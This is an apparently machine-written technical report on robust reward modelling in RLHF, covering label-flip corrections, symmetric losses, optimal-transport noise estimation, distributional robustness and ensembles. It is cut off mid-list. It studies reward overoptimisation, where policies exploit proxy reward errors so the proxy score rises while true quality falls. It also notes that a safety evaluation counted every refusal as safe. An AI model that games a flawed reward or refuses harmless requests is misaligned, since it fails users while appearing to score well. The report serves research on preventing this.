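# Combining robust reward modelling with robust policy optimisation in RLHF

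## The RLHF pipeline and where reward error enters it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives a numerical score to any response to a prompt. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its responses score well. The method suits qualities such as politeness or tone because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians.

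The second stage optimises the reward model's score as if it were the true goal, but the score is only an estimate. When the reward model overrates a response, training pushes the language model towards that response as if it were good. A robust loss changes how the reward model learns, to limit the damage from wrong labels or shifted data. A robust policy objective leaves the reward model unchanged and allows for its errors, often through pessimism, which means scoring a policy by a low estimate of its reward where the reward model is uncertain. Combining the two makes sense only if they correct different errors, so it matters how each error arises.

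### From comparisons to a score

The pipeline starts with a language model fine-tuned on example answers. A frozen copy becomes the reference policy, where "policy" means a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For each prompt x, developers sample two responses from the fine-tuned model, and an annotator marks one (y₁) as preferred to the other (y₂).

To turn such choices into scores, RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two rewards:

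P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The reward model is fitted by choosing r to minimise the logistic loss, the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over the data. The loss is close to zero on a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, but grows roughly in proportion to the margin on a pair that it ranks the wrong way round. This is reasonable if the labels are right, but it gives wrong labels too much influence. At a margin of 3, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap is about twenty times as large for a reversed label as for a correct label on the same pair.

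Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of the score. The formula also allows for considerable ordinary noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a large reward model, and 33.6% of the labels disagreed with a strict ranking by score. The logistic loss accounts for this kind of disagreement, which is most common between responses of similar quality, but not for errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, which reverse the label at some flip rate ε however large the gap in quality.

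### From the score to a policy

The second stage looks for a policy π that scores well without moving far from the reference policy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

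π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To check it, solve this equation for r and put the result back into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes when π = π*.

Under the optimal policy, the ratio of two responses' probabilities equals their ratio under the reference policy times exp(reward gap / β), because the normalising constant Z(x) cancels. If the reward model overrates one response by an amount e, the optimal policy therefore multiplies that response's odds by exp(e/β). With β = 0.5, an overestimate of one point multiplies the odds by 7.4, and an overestimate of 3.5 points multiplies them by about 1,100. A larger β reduces this factor, but it also weakens the effect of accurate reward differences in the same proportion.

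Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so algorithms approximate the optimum. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above the prediction of a second network, called the value function or critic. It clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to keep each update small. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to each prompt and normalises their rewards within the group, so a response is favoured if it scores above the group's average.

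Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, without training the policy. The conventional formula for its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard account of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score is the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores are the proxy reward. They then optimised against the proxies with PPO and best-of-n, and tracked both scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. The proxy reward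 kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first, peaked, and then fell. Training that keeps raising the proxy reward while true quality drops is called overoptimisation.

The curve d(a − b·d) fitted the gold reward for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) fitted it for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b replace the original's α and β. The coefficient b, which governs the decline, shrank smoothly as the proxies grew.

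The gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though their data held no wrong labels, which matters for the choice of remedy. They always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. Independent noise in the scores would not explain the fall either, if the noise is normal or tightly bounded. They show that when the proxy equals the gold reward plus such noise, optimising the proxy partly selects for noise but still increases the gold reward. They attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's failures on responses outside its training distribution. For instance, a proxy trained on comparisons that longer answers won may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

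In their PPO runs, the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, but it did not increase the gold reward at a given divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

Those were GPT-3 models, but newer models show the same pattern. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model with no KL penalty against a proxy that agreed with a separate gold evaluator on 85.7% of pairs. Under PPO, the gold reward peaked at 1.20 above the starting model, when the proxy reward had risen by 2.35. Under GRPO, the gold reward peaked at 1.27 above the starting model, when the proxy reward had risen by 2.80. At both peaks, the gold gain was about half the proxy gain. The effect also occurs without a Bradley-Terry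 reward. In a medical task in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward comes from written grading criteria, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best attainable gold gain grew with the square root of log M. In the idealised model behind that law, squaring the dataset size increases the gain by about 40%. The trend also held with noisy labels, though the fit was slightly looser. They measured it with best-of-n and with a reweighting of sampled responses, so the law has not yet been tested on trained policies.

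Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. For example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n loses nothing (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). The effect depends on where the errors lie. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that misjudge different parts of the quality range. When the errors were among high-scoring responses, results looked acceptable at small KL but collapsed as KL grew. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% or so of responses correctly came close to the best achievable win rate at moderate KL. Average accuracy on a test set may not reveal this difference at all.

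### Three ways for the reward to be wrong

Wrong labels enter the pipeline before the reward model is trained. Some are slips, while others reflect annotators' differences in expertise, attention or values. Liu and colleagues warn that a model that assumes one shared standard of preference can give biased rewards. The reward-model stage is the natural place to address wrong labels, since it is the only stage that uses individual labels and can give suspicious ones less weight. Policy training uses only the resulting scores. A cautious policy objective can rely less on those scores where several reward models disagree, but models trained on the same wrong labels may well agree on the wrong score.

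The other two errors arise when the reward model scores text unlike its training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) separates them into prompt shift, where the prompts differ from those in training, and response shift, where the prompts are of the same kind but the responses come from a different source. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured each separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy at picking the preferred summary was 72.3% in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. Translation is a crude kind of shift, and they tested one reward model on one dataset, so the order of the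 results is more informative than the size of the differences. In a second test, which scrambled words at random, accuracy fell faster than confidence under mild response shift, which is a problem for any method that relies on the model's confidence.

Prompt shift can cause reward errors even if the policy stays identical to the reference policy, because the reward model may score that policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts incorrectly. A KL penalty therefore cannot remove this source of error. Developers can collect comparisons on a wider range of prompts, or train the reward model or the policy to perform well under the worst plausible mix of prompts. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) aims to make the reward model, the policy or both robust in this way, and adds that human preferences may also drift over time.

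Response shift is different because policy training creates it. The reward model is trained on the reference policy's responses, and every update makes the current policy's responses less like them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's responses would not fix this if no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Infinite data would then yield the parameters that best fit preferences over those responses. These are generally not the best parameters for a later policy's responses, so later updates follow an inaccurate reward.

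The policy stage can limit response shift by staying close to the reference policy or by penalising uncertain responses. Retraining the reward model during policy training can also help. Ackermann and colleagues do this with the same labelled pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. In a summarisation test with a one-billion-parameter model, their method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% under plain PPO to 71.7%. Part of this gain came from another change, which was to move the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy. That change alone, with the original reward model, reached 67.5%. These figures come from a single random seed.

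Correcting every wrong label would not change Gao and colleagues' curve, because their data had no wrong labels. Caution about unfamiliar responses, in turn, does not address wrong labels. If reversed labels cause the reward model to score the worse of two common responses higher, the policy can shift towards that response with only a small increase in KL divergence, in a region where data are plentiful and the reward model's predictions appear reliable.

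### A three-response example

The rest of this report uses an example small enough to work through by hand. It has one prompt, three possible responses, and four reward models trained on the preference data.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Scores from the four reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 0.45 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 0.05 | −1 | 4, 4, 4, −2 |

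All four models score the common responses correctly. C is rare, and only about 95 of 1,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy would compare it with A or B. Three of the models score C far too high, and the fourth lowers its score.

Suppose the developers set β = 0.5 and average the four scores, which gives C a reward of 2.5. The formula for the optimum multiplies A's reference probability by exp(2), B's by exp(0) and C's by exp(5). The products are 3.69, 0.45 and 7.42, and dividing by their sum puts 64% of the probability on C. The policy's true value drops from 0.45 to about −0.32, while the mean score triples. The table gives the same calculation for other values of β and, in the last row, for a policy trained on the true reward.

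| Policy | A | B | C | Mean score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Mean score, β = 4 | 54% | 38% | 8% | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Mean score, β = 1 | 56% | 19% | 25% | 1.19 | 0.31 |
| Mean score, β = 0.5 | 32% | 4% | 64% | 1.92 | −0.32 |
| True reward, β = 0.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.2% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Over the first four rows, the mean score keeps rising, while the true value rises slightly and then falls. This is a small-scale version of the curve reported by Gao and colleagues. Best-of-n on the mean score follows the same pattern, with a true value of 0.62 at n = 3 and −0.12 at n = 16, by which point the samples probably include C.

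A smaller reward error can also favour the wrong output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) builds a similar case in which the least acceptable of three outputs gets a reward of 0.64, against 0.62 for the best, and a smaller KL coefficient again lets the policy shift further towards it. In the A/B/C case, the data at least contain a warning, because the four models agree about A and B but disagree by six points about C. Taking the mean discards this disagreement.

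## Training the reward model on unreliable preference labels

Reversed labels pull a reward model's scores towards each other, as well as making them noisier. Collecting more labels of the same quality only makes the wrong scores look more certain. A single pair of responses is enough to show this.

### What a 20% flip rate does to one pair

Take responses A and C from the three-response example, whose true rewards are 1 and −1. The gap is 2, so under the Bradley-Terry model an annotator who makes no slips prefers A with probability p = σ(2) = 0.881. Now suppose that slips reverse 20% of labels at random. A can win a label in two ways: the annotator prefers A and the label survives, or the annotator prefers C and a slip reverses the label. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write the resulting probability as

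q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p),

which here is 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.728. The logistic loss takes q at face value and fits the gap whose sigmoid is 0.728. That gap is about 0.99, half the true one.

With 10,000 labels on this pair, the standard error of the fitted gap is 1/√(10,000 × q(1 − q)), or about 0.02. The 95% interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.03, far below 2. Collecting 40,000 labels would halve the interval's width without moving its centre. If a policy objective subtracted a penalty for statistical uncertainty based on this interval, the penalty would be tiny.

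Label noise shrinks large gaps by a greater factor than small ones, so developers can't correct the scores by multiplying them all by the same number. At a 20% flip rate, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.57 and a true gap of 4 becomes 1.32. No gap comes out above 1.39, because even a perfect response wins only 80% of its labels. The shrunken gaps also don't add up. In the example, A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, so separate fits give 0.57 for A over B, 0.57 for B over C and 0.99 for A over C, but 0.57 + 0.57 is 1.14. No three scores reproduce all the noisy probabilities, so the fit is a compromise that depends on which pairs annotators compared most often. The direction of each preference stays the same as long as the flip rate is below 50%, because q is then above one half exactly when p is.

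### Correcting for a known flip rate

The oldest remedy, label smoothing, treats every label as only probably right. Write z for the score of the response marked better minus the score of the other, and ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) for the logistic loss. The smoothed loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z).

For a single label, this loss is lowest at σ(z) = 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.2 training does not push the margin past 1.39. This limits overconfidence but makes the reward estimate less accurate, because the labels already contain the flips and smoothing mixes them in a second time. The average target becomes 0.8 × 0.728 + 0.2 × 0.272 = 0.637, which gives a fitted gap of 0.56. Label smoothing is reasonable for keeping a large network from memorising individual labels, but it doesn't help if the policy stage needs the true reward scale.

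Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, took a different correction from the theory of classification with noisy labels. It subtracts the contribution of the flips instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

The correction is unbiased because its average over the flips is ℓ(z), the loss on the true label. The loss receives the true label with probability 1 − ε and the reversed one with probability ε. In the average, the ℓ(−z) terms cancel and ℓ(z) has the coefficient (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which the correction divides out.

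In the example it amounts to solving for p, which gives (0.728 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.881 and hence a gap of 2. The standard error rises to about 0.07, three times the earlier one. Dividing by 0.6 magnifies the sampling error, and the sigmoid is flatter at a gap of 2 than at 0.99, so the same error in probability moves the gap further. The 95% interval is now wider, at about 1.86 to 2.14, and contains the true gap.

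All of this requires the right ε. If the rate is uncertain, it is safer to guess low, because overestimating it causes larger errors than underestimating it. When the true rate is 20%, entering 15% gives a gap of 1.56, while entering 25% gives 3.10. Anything above about 27% gives no finite answer, since A would have to win more than 100% of the clean labels.

The flip correction has another problem when each pair has only one label, as is usual in preference data. The term −εℓ(−z) falls without limit as the margin z grows, so the corrected loss for a single pair has no minimum. Xu and colleagues compare losses by gradient weight, meaning how strongly a pair pushes its margin in the direction of its label. For the logistic loss the weight is 1 − σ(z), which approaches zero once the model ranks the pair as labelled by a wide margin. The flip correction adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε), which is one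 third at a 20% flip rate, so the gradient never vanishes. A network large enough to fit individual pairs can therefore keep lowering this loss indefinitely just by increasing their margins.

Xu and colleagues avoid this by putting the flips inside the likelihood:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

This loss also recovers 2 on the A–C pair, with the same standard error, but its values are bounded. Training can therefore behave very differently even though the two losses have the same optimum.

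Experiments with language models give the unbiased correction little support. Most of them test the losses but not the two-stage pipeline, because they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, after reversing 40% of the labels. Plain DPO won 55.5% of comparisons with reference responses, DPO with label smoothing won 54.4%, and DPO with the unbiased correction won 55.2%, even though they gave the correction the true flip rate. The correction did worse in a test by Xu and colleagues, where the chance of a flip depended on the text. At 40% flips, a one-billion-parameter model trained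 with it ranked 47.7% of clean test pairs correctly, against 51.9% for plain DPO.

### Symmetric losses and the missing scale

Nishimori and colleagues propose losses that need no flip rate at all. The condition is that

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for some constant K. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), satisfies it with K = 1. The logistic loss does not: the sum is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 3.10 at a margin of 3.

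A short calculation shows why the condition works. Let R be a reward model's average loss on clean labels. Its average loss on noisy labels is (1 − ε)R + ε(K − R), which simplifies to (1 − 2ε)R + εK. Label flips rescale and shift every candidate model's loss in the same way, so the model with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean ones. This holds even for a small network that cannot fit every pair.

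The sigmoid loss discards the size of the reward gaps. If a share q of the labels favours A, the average loss on the pair is q − (2q − 1)σ(z), which keeps falling as the gap z grows for any q above one half. The optimal gap is therefore infinite whether the majority is 51% or 99%, and the trained gap depends on the network, the learning rate and the stopping time.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the reward model still ranks responses correctly, the optimal KL-regularised policy has a higher true reward than the reference policy, but the improvement can be small. Suppose a reward model correctly ranks A, B and C but scores them 1, 0.99 and −1. At β = 0.5, the resulting policy has a true reward of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for the reference policy and 0.89 for a policy trained on the true reward. The proof also assumes unlimited data, some chance of comparing every pair, and label flips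 that do not depend on the responses' content.

The paper extends the argument to annotators who err more often in one direction. Swapping the two responses in a pair reverses its label, so the paper treats this uneven noise as equivalent to a flip rate that is the same in both directions and equal to the average. That is plausible for annotators who tend to choose whichever response appears first. It fails in one of the paper's motivating cases, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. Every pair in which GPT-3.5's output was better then has the wrong label, so the flip rate for those pairs is 100%, while the theorem requires less than 50%. Those pairs can't be identified from the labels.

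The advantage is large on data that fit the assumptions. Nishimori and colleagues built 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits in which the larger digit has the higher reward, reversed some of the labels, and trained a small network for a hundred epochs. They measured how often the network picked the larger digit in clean test pairs.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
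| Unhinged (symmetric) | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp (symmetric) | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The unhinged loss, a straight line 1 − z, satisfies the symmetry condition but is much worse than the ramp and sigmoid losses, so symmetry alone does not explain the pattern. The ramp and sigmoid losses also flatten out at large negative margins, so no single pair can dominate.

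The gain is smaller with language models. In the UltraFeedback test with 40% of labels flipped, the model trained with the sigmoid loss won 60.7% of comparisons, 5.2 points more than plain DPO. It already led by 3 points with no added flips, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to the injected noise, although UltraFeedback's own labels are also imperfect.

### When some labels are less reliable than others

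So far every label has had the same chance of being wrong. Real annotators slip more on some pairs than on others, for example when both responses are long and reasonable. One way to allow for this is to give each pair its own correction and assume that most corrections are zero. R3M, which Bukharin and colleagues published in 2024 in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, adds an offset δᵢ to the margin of each pair and charges for using it:

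minimise the average of ℓ(zᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|.

If the reward model's scores strongly contradict a label, a positive offset can absorb the disagreement with less added loss than a change in the reward model. At the best offset, the penalty caps the gradient weight at λ and leaves smaller weights at their logistic values. With λ = 0.5, the offsets are non-zero only on pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to their label.

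The method's guarantee assumes that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, so it doesn't cover a constant 20% error rate. The method can also distort the reward when no labels are mistaken. Suppose 12% of annotators prefer C to A simply because preferences vary, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a reward gap of 2. With λ = 0.5, the loss discounts this minority as partly mistaken and fits a gap of about 2.6. A correction designed for outliers cannot distinguish honest disagreement from mistakes, and honest disagreement is common in preference data.

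Xu and colleagues predict each pair's flip rate from features that plausibly affect annotators, instead of using free offsets. The features are the length of the responses, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the margin between the implied rewards. A logistic regression turns these features into εᵢ, which replaces the single ε in the likelihood above. Training alternates between the flip model and the policy. If εᵢ rises above 50%, the gradient reverses and the pair counts as evidence for the response the annotator rejected.

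With 40% of UltraFeedback's preference labels flipped, Xu and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, against 51.9% for plain DPO. The win rate rose less, from 64.4% with DPO to 69.8% with their method. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 56.1% to 68.5%. Another logistic model of text features generated the flips in these tests, so the noise was of the kind the method was designed to handle, although Xu and colleagues restricted the method's own flip model to the length features.

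The weak point is that the flip model and the policy depend on each other. The flip model learns which labels are unreliable partly from the policy's own preferences, and the policy learns from the labels the flip model treats as reliable. With 20% of the labels flipped in a second dataset, three training schedules reached win rates of 53% to 77% without a warm-up phase for the flip model, and 70% to 83% with one.

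### Estimating noise with optimal transport

Two methods from 2026 use a label's neighbours as evidence about that label. Both use optimal transport, which measures the distance between two distributions as the least total cost of moving one onto the other. Both also score one response at a time against a label of good or bad, rather than comparing pairs of responses. This format suits clicks and likes.

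Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, call their method SelectiveRM. It works in three steps:

1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together.
2. The method computes the cost of matching every labelled example to every prediction. The cost is the distance between the texts plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
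3. It finds the cheapest matching that covers only a share κ of the data, and trains the reward model on the matched examples.

A label that contradicts the predictions for similar texts is hard to match, so it tends to fall into the share left out. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. In an ablation on HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, the reward model explained 25.9% of the variance (R²) in clean test labels when training matched every example, and 30.8% when it left some out.

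They need the overall noise rate to set κ, and they estimate it with Cleanlab, an open-source tool. Cleanlab predicts each example's label with a classifier that was not trained on that example, then flags labels that contradict a confident prediction. Pan and colleagues applied it to five public datasets.

| Dataset | Annotators | Examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
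| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The last two rows report how often a classifier flagged a label because it disagreed with it. These are not flip rates, since the classifier may be the one that is wrong. Ordinary disagreement also produces flags. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, a third of labels disagreed with the strict ranking even though none of them was a mistake. HH-RLHF and SHP are also comparison datasets, so a method that judges each response alone will have difficulty distinguishing an error from a correct label that prefers a poor response to a worse one. The low figures may understate the errors, because a classifier can learn a bias that annotators share and then fail to flag the labels it affects.

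Pan and colleagues therefore use the three datasets with few flags, treat their labels as correct, and flip some of them. At a 20% flip rate, SelectiveRM raised the R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 noise-handling baselines reached 0.275, 0.456 and 0.752, so the gain over the best baseline is modest. The theorem bounds the error only on the examples that the method keeps. If a group of unusual but correct labels looks inconsistent with its neighbours, the method can drop the whole group without changing the bound. Pan and colleagues concede that the method would fail on noise that imitates a consistent pattern.

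In their later paper, *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep every example and estimate how unreliable each one is. They allow two flip rates for each text x: μ(x), the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and ν(x), the chance that a bad response gets a good one. Noisy labels alone cannot identify these rates, so the method also needs a small set of labels known to be right, such as those from an expert audit. In the main experiments this set is 5% of the training data.

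A small network guesses μ(x) and ν(x), and the method uses the guesses to undo the noise. A label r, equal to 1 for good and 0 for bad, becomes (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). With both rates at 20%, a good label becomes 1.33 and a bad one −0.33. Neither value makes sense by itself, but a truly good response averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. Optimal transport then compares these recovered labels, together with their texts, with the clean set, and training adjusts the guesses until the two distributions match. Finally, the reward model trains on a version of the unbiased flip correction with the estimated rates. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses for a good and a bad label, a good label contributes

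[(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν),

and a bad label contributes the mirror image. When μ and ν are equal and constant, this is the Chowdhury correction.

The result is unbiased if the estimated rates are right. The proof that the estimates converge to the true rates requires clean examples of both good and bad responses near every text. Clear-cut cases violate this requirement, because texts very similar to a plainly dangerous answer are likely to be bad too.

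To test the method, Pan and colleagues flipped preference labels with a probability that depended on the scores of a separate model trained on clean data. The figures below are R² on clean test labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef (best baseline) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
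| CleanRM, one flip rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM, flips inside the likelihood | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A negative value means that the model predicts worse than a constant guess at the average. Most of the improvement comes from estimating separate rates, as expected, because the noise was built to vary. In the last two rows, the unbiased correction beat the likelihood version here, although it did poorly in the DPO tests. This may be because CleanRM trains a small head on top of an existing reward model, which leaves less room for the runaway margins that a corrected loss permits.

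Several baselines that used clean labels still fell short of SelectiveRM, which used none, so access to clean labels does not explain CleanRM's lead. But the comparison omits an obvious control, a reward model trained on the clean 5% alone. CleanRM also has a higher mean absolute error than some baselines. On HelpSteer, its error is 0.163, against 0.076 for the best baseline. This matters little for a policy stage that needs calibrated scores, because when the true labels are 0 or 1, absolute error favours confident guesses, while squared error, on which R² depends, favours calibrated probabilities.

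Both projects then trained policies with GRPO on PKU-SafeRLHF rewards and measured how often a language model judged the policies' responses to adversarial prompts safe. With SelectiveRM's reward, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 21.7% to 26.8% on FFT, a toxicity test. In the CleanRM experiments, which used Qwen3-8B, the HarmBench score was 66.5% with the uncorrected reward, 72.7% with SelectiveRM, 74.9% with TrainRef and 79.4% with CleanRM. The FFT scores, in the same order, were 28.7%, 43.2%, 44.3% and 51.5%. The four rewards ranked the same way with a Llama model.

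Better reward models did therefore produce safer policies. But the judge counted every refusal as safe, and no test checked whether the policies still answered harmless questions. Training also lasted only 20 updates, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. The CleanRM team chose that length because it avoided overoptimisation. The results show that cleaner labels provide a better training signal for short runs. They cannot show how long the reward model stays reliable under further optimisation, which is where a robust policy objective would have to prove useful.

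### Why noise tolerance conflicts with distributional robustness

Developers who worry about prompt shift may want to train the reward model with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), as *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* does. The loss is then

minimise over r the largest average of ℓ over all data distributions within distance ρ of the training data.

If KL divergence measures the distance, the worst distribution multiplies each pair's weight by a factor proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), where the temperature τ falls as the budget ρ grows. This gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, since they may represent a kind of prompt that is rare in training but common in use. But a pair can have a high loss because either the model or the label is wrong, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

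The losses discussed so far treat such pairs very differently. For a flip rate of 20%, the table gives the gradient weight of a pair that the model correctly ranks by a margin of 3, first with a correct label and then with a reversed one.

| Loss | Correct label | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Label smoothing | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| Unbiased flip correction | 0.38 | 1.29 |
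| Flips inside the likelihood | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Sparse offsets, λ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The negative entry means label smoothing reduces the margin. Most of these losses weaken the pull of a reversed label. The flip correction strengthens it but strengthens the pull of correct labels more, so the ratio of reversed to correct pull still drops from 20 to 3.4.

DRO has the opposite effect. At τ = 1 with the logistic loss, it gives the reversed label 20 times the weight of the correct one. The reversed label's gradient was already 20 times as large, so its total influence is about 400 times as large. If 20% of such pairs have reversed labels, the reversed pairs hold 83% of the weight after reweighting. A reward model trained this way could easily learn the annotators' mistakes.

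Correcting the loss first does not necessarily help. The unbiased correction gives the reversed pair a loss of 4.05 and the correct pair a loss of −0.95, a difference of 5, which raises the ratio of their weights from 20 to about 148. The correction is unbiased only on average, and choosing the worst case pair by pair removes the averaging. The sigmoid loss, whose values lie between 0 and 1, reduces the ratio to 2.5 but also protects less against genuinely difficult pairs.

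It is probably better for DRO to reweight large groups of prompts, such as topics or languages, using a corrected loss to compute each group's average. The effects of flipped labels then cancel within each group before DRO selects the worst one. This requires decent estimates of each group's flip rate, because otherwise a topic that annotators often mislabel would be mistaken for one on which the reward model is weak. None of the experiments above tests this approach.

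### What the policy stage receives

A policy objective that weighs reward against KL divergence needs rewards on a meaningful scale, because its optimum depends on reward gaps divided by β. An objective that penalises uncertainty needs an error estimate for the responses that the policy generates. None of the losses discussed here provides that estimate. R3M's offsets and CleanRM's flip rates describe uncertainty about training labels, so they don't cover new kinds of responses, which have no labels.

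| Loss | What it needs | Scale or ranking | Uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Labels without slips | Calibrated scale; compressed if labels flip | None |
| Label smoothing | A chosen ε | Compressed scale | None |
| Unbiased flip correction | The true ε | Calibrated scale, with more sampling error | None |
| Flips inside the likelihood | ε, or features that predict it | Calibrated scale | Of labels, if ε varies by pair |
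| Symmetric | Flips below 50% and unrelated to content | Ranking only | None |
| Sparse offsets (R3M) | Few wrong labels | Approximate scale; inflated by honest disagreement | Of labels |
| SelectiveRM | Overall noise rate; similar texts with similar labels | Approximate scale for the examples kept | Of labels, as kept or dropped |
| CleanRM | A small clean set | Calibrated probability that a single response is good | Of labels |
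| DRO | A budget ρ | Scale fitted to the hardest pairs, not calibrated | None |

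## Estimating reward uncertainty and subtracting it from the reward

A loss that tolerates wrong labels can improve a reward model's scores, but it doesn't show which scores are unreliable. The most direct way to find out is to train an ensemble, meaning several reward models for the same job, and compare their scores. The models should give similar scores where the preference data determine which response is better. Elsewhere, each model extrapolates in its own way and the scores can diverge. In the three-response example, three models score C at 4 and the fourth scores it at −2. A cautious developer would lower C's reward because of this disagreement, but it is difficult to decide by how much.

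### Rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning k scores into one reward:

- Mean optimisation uses the average score, μ.
- Worst-case optimisation (WCO) uses the lowest score.
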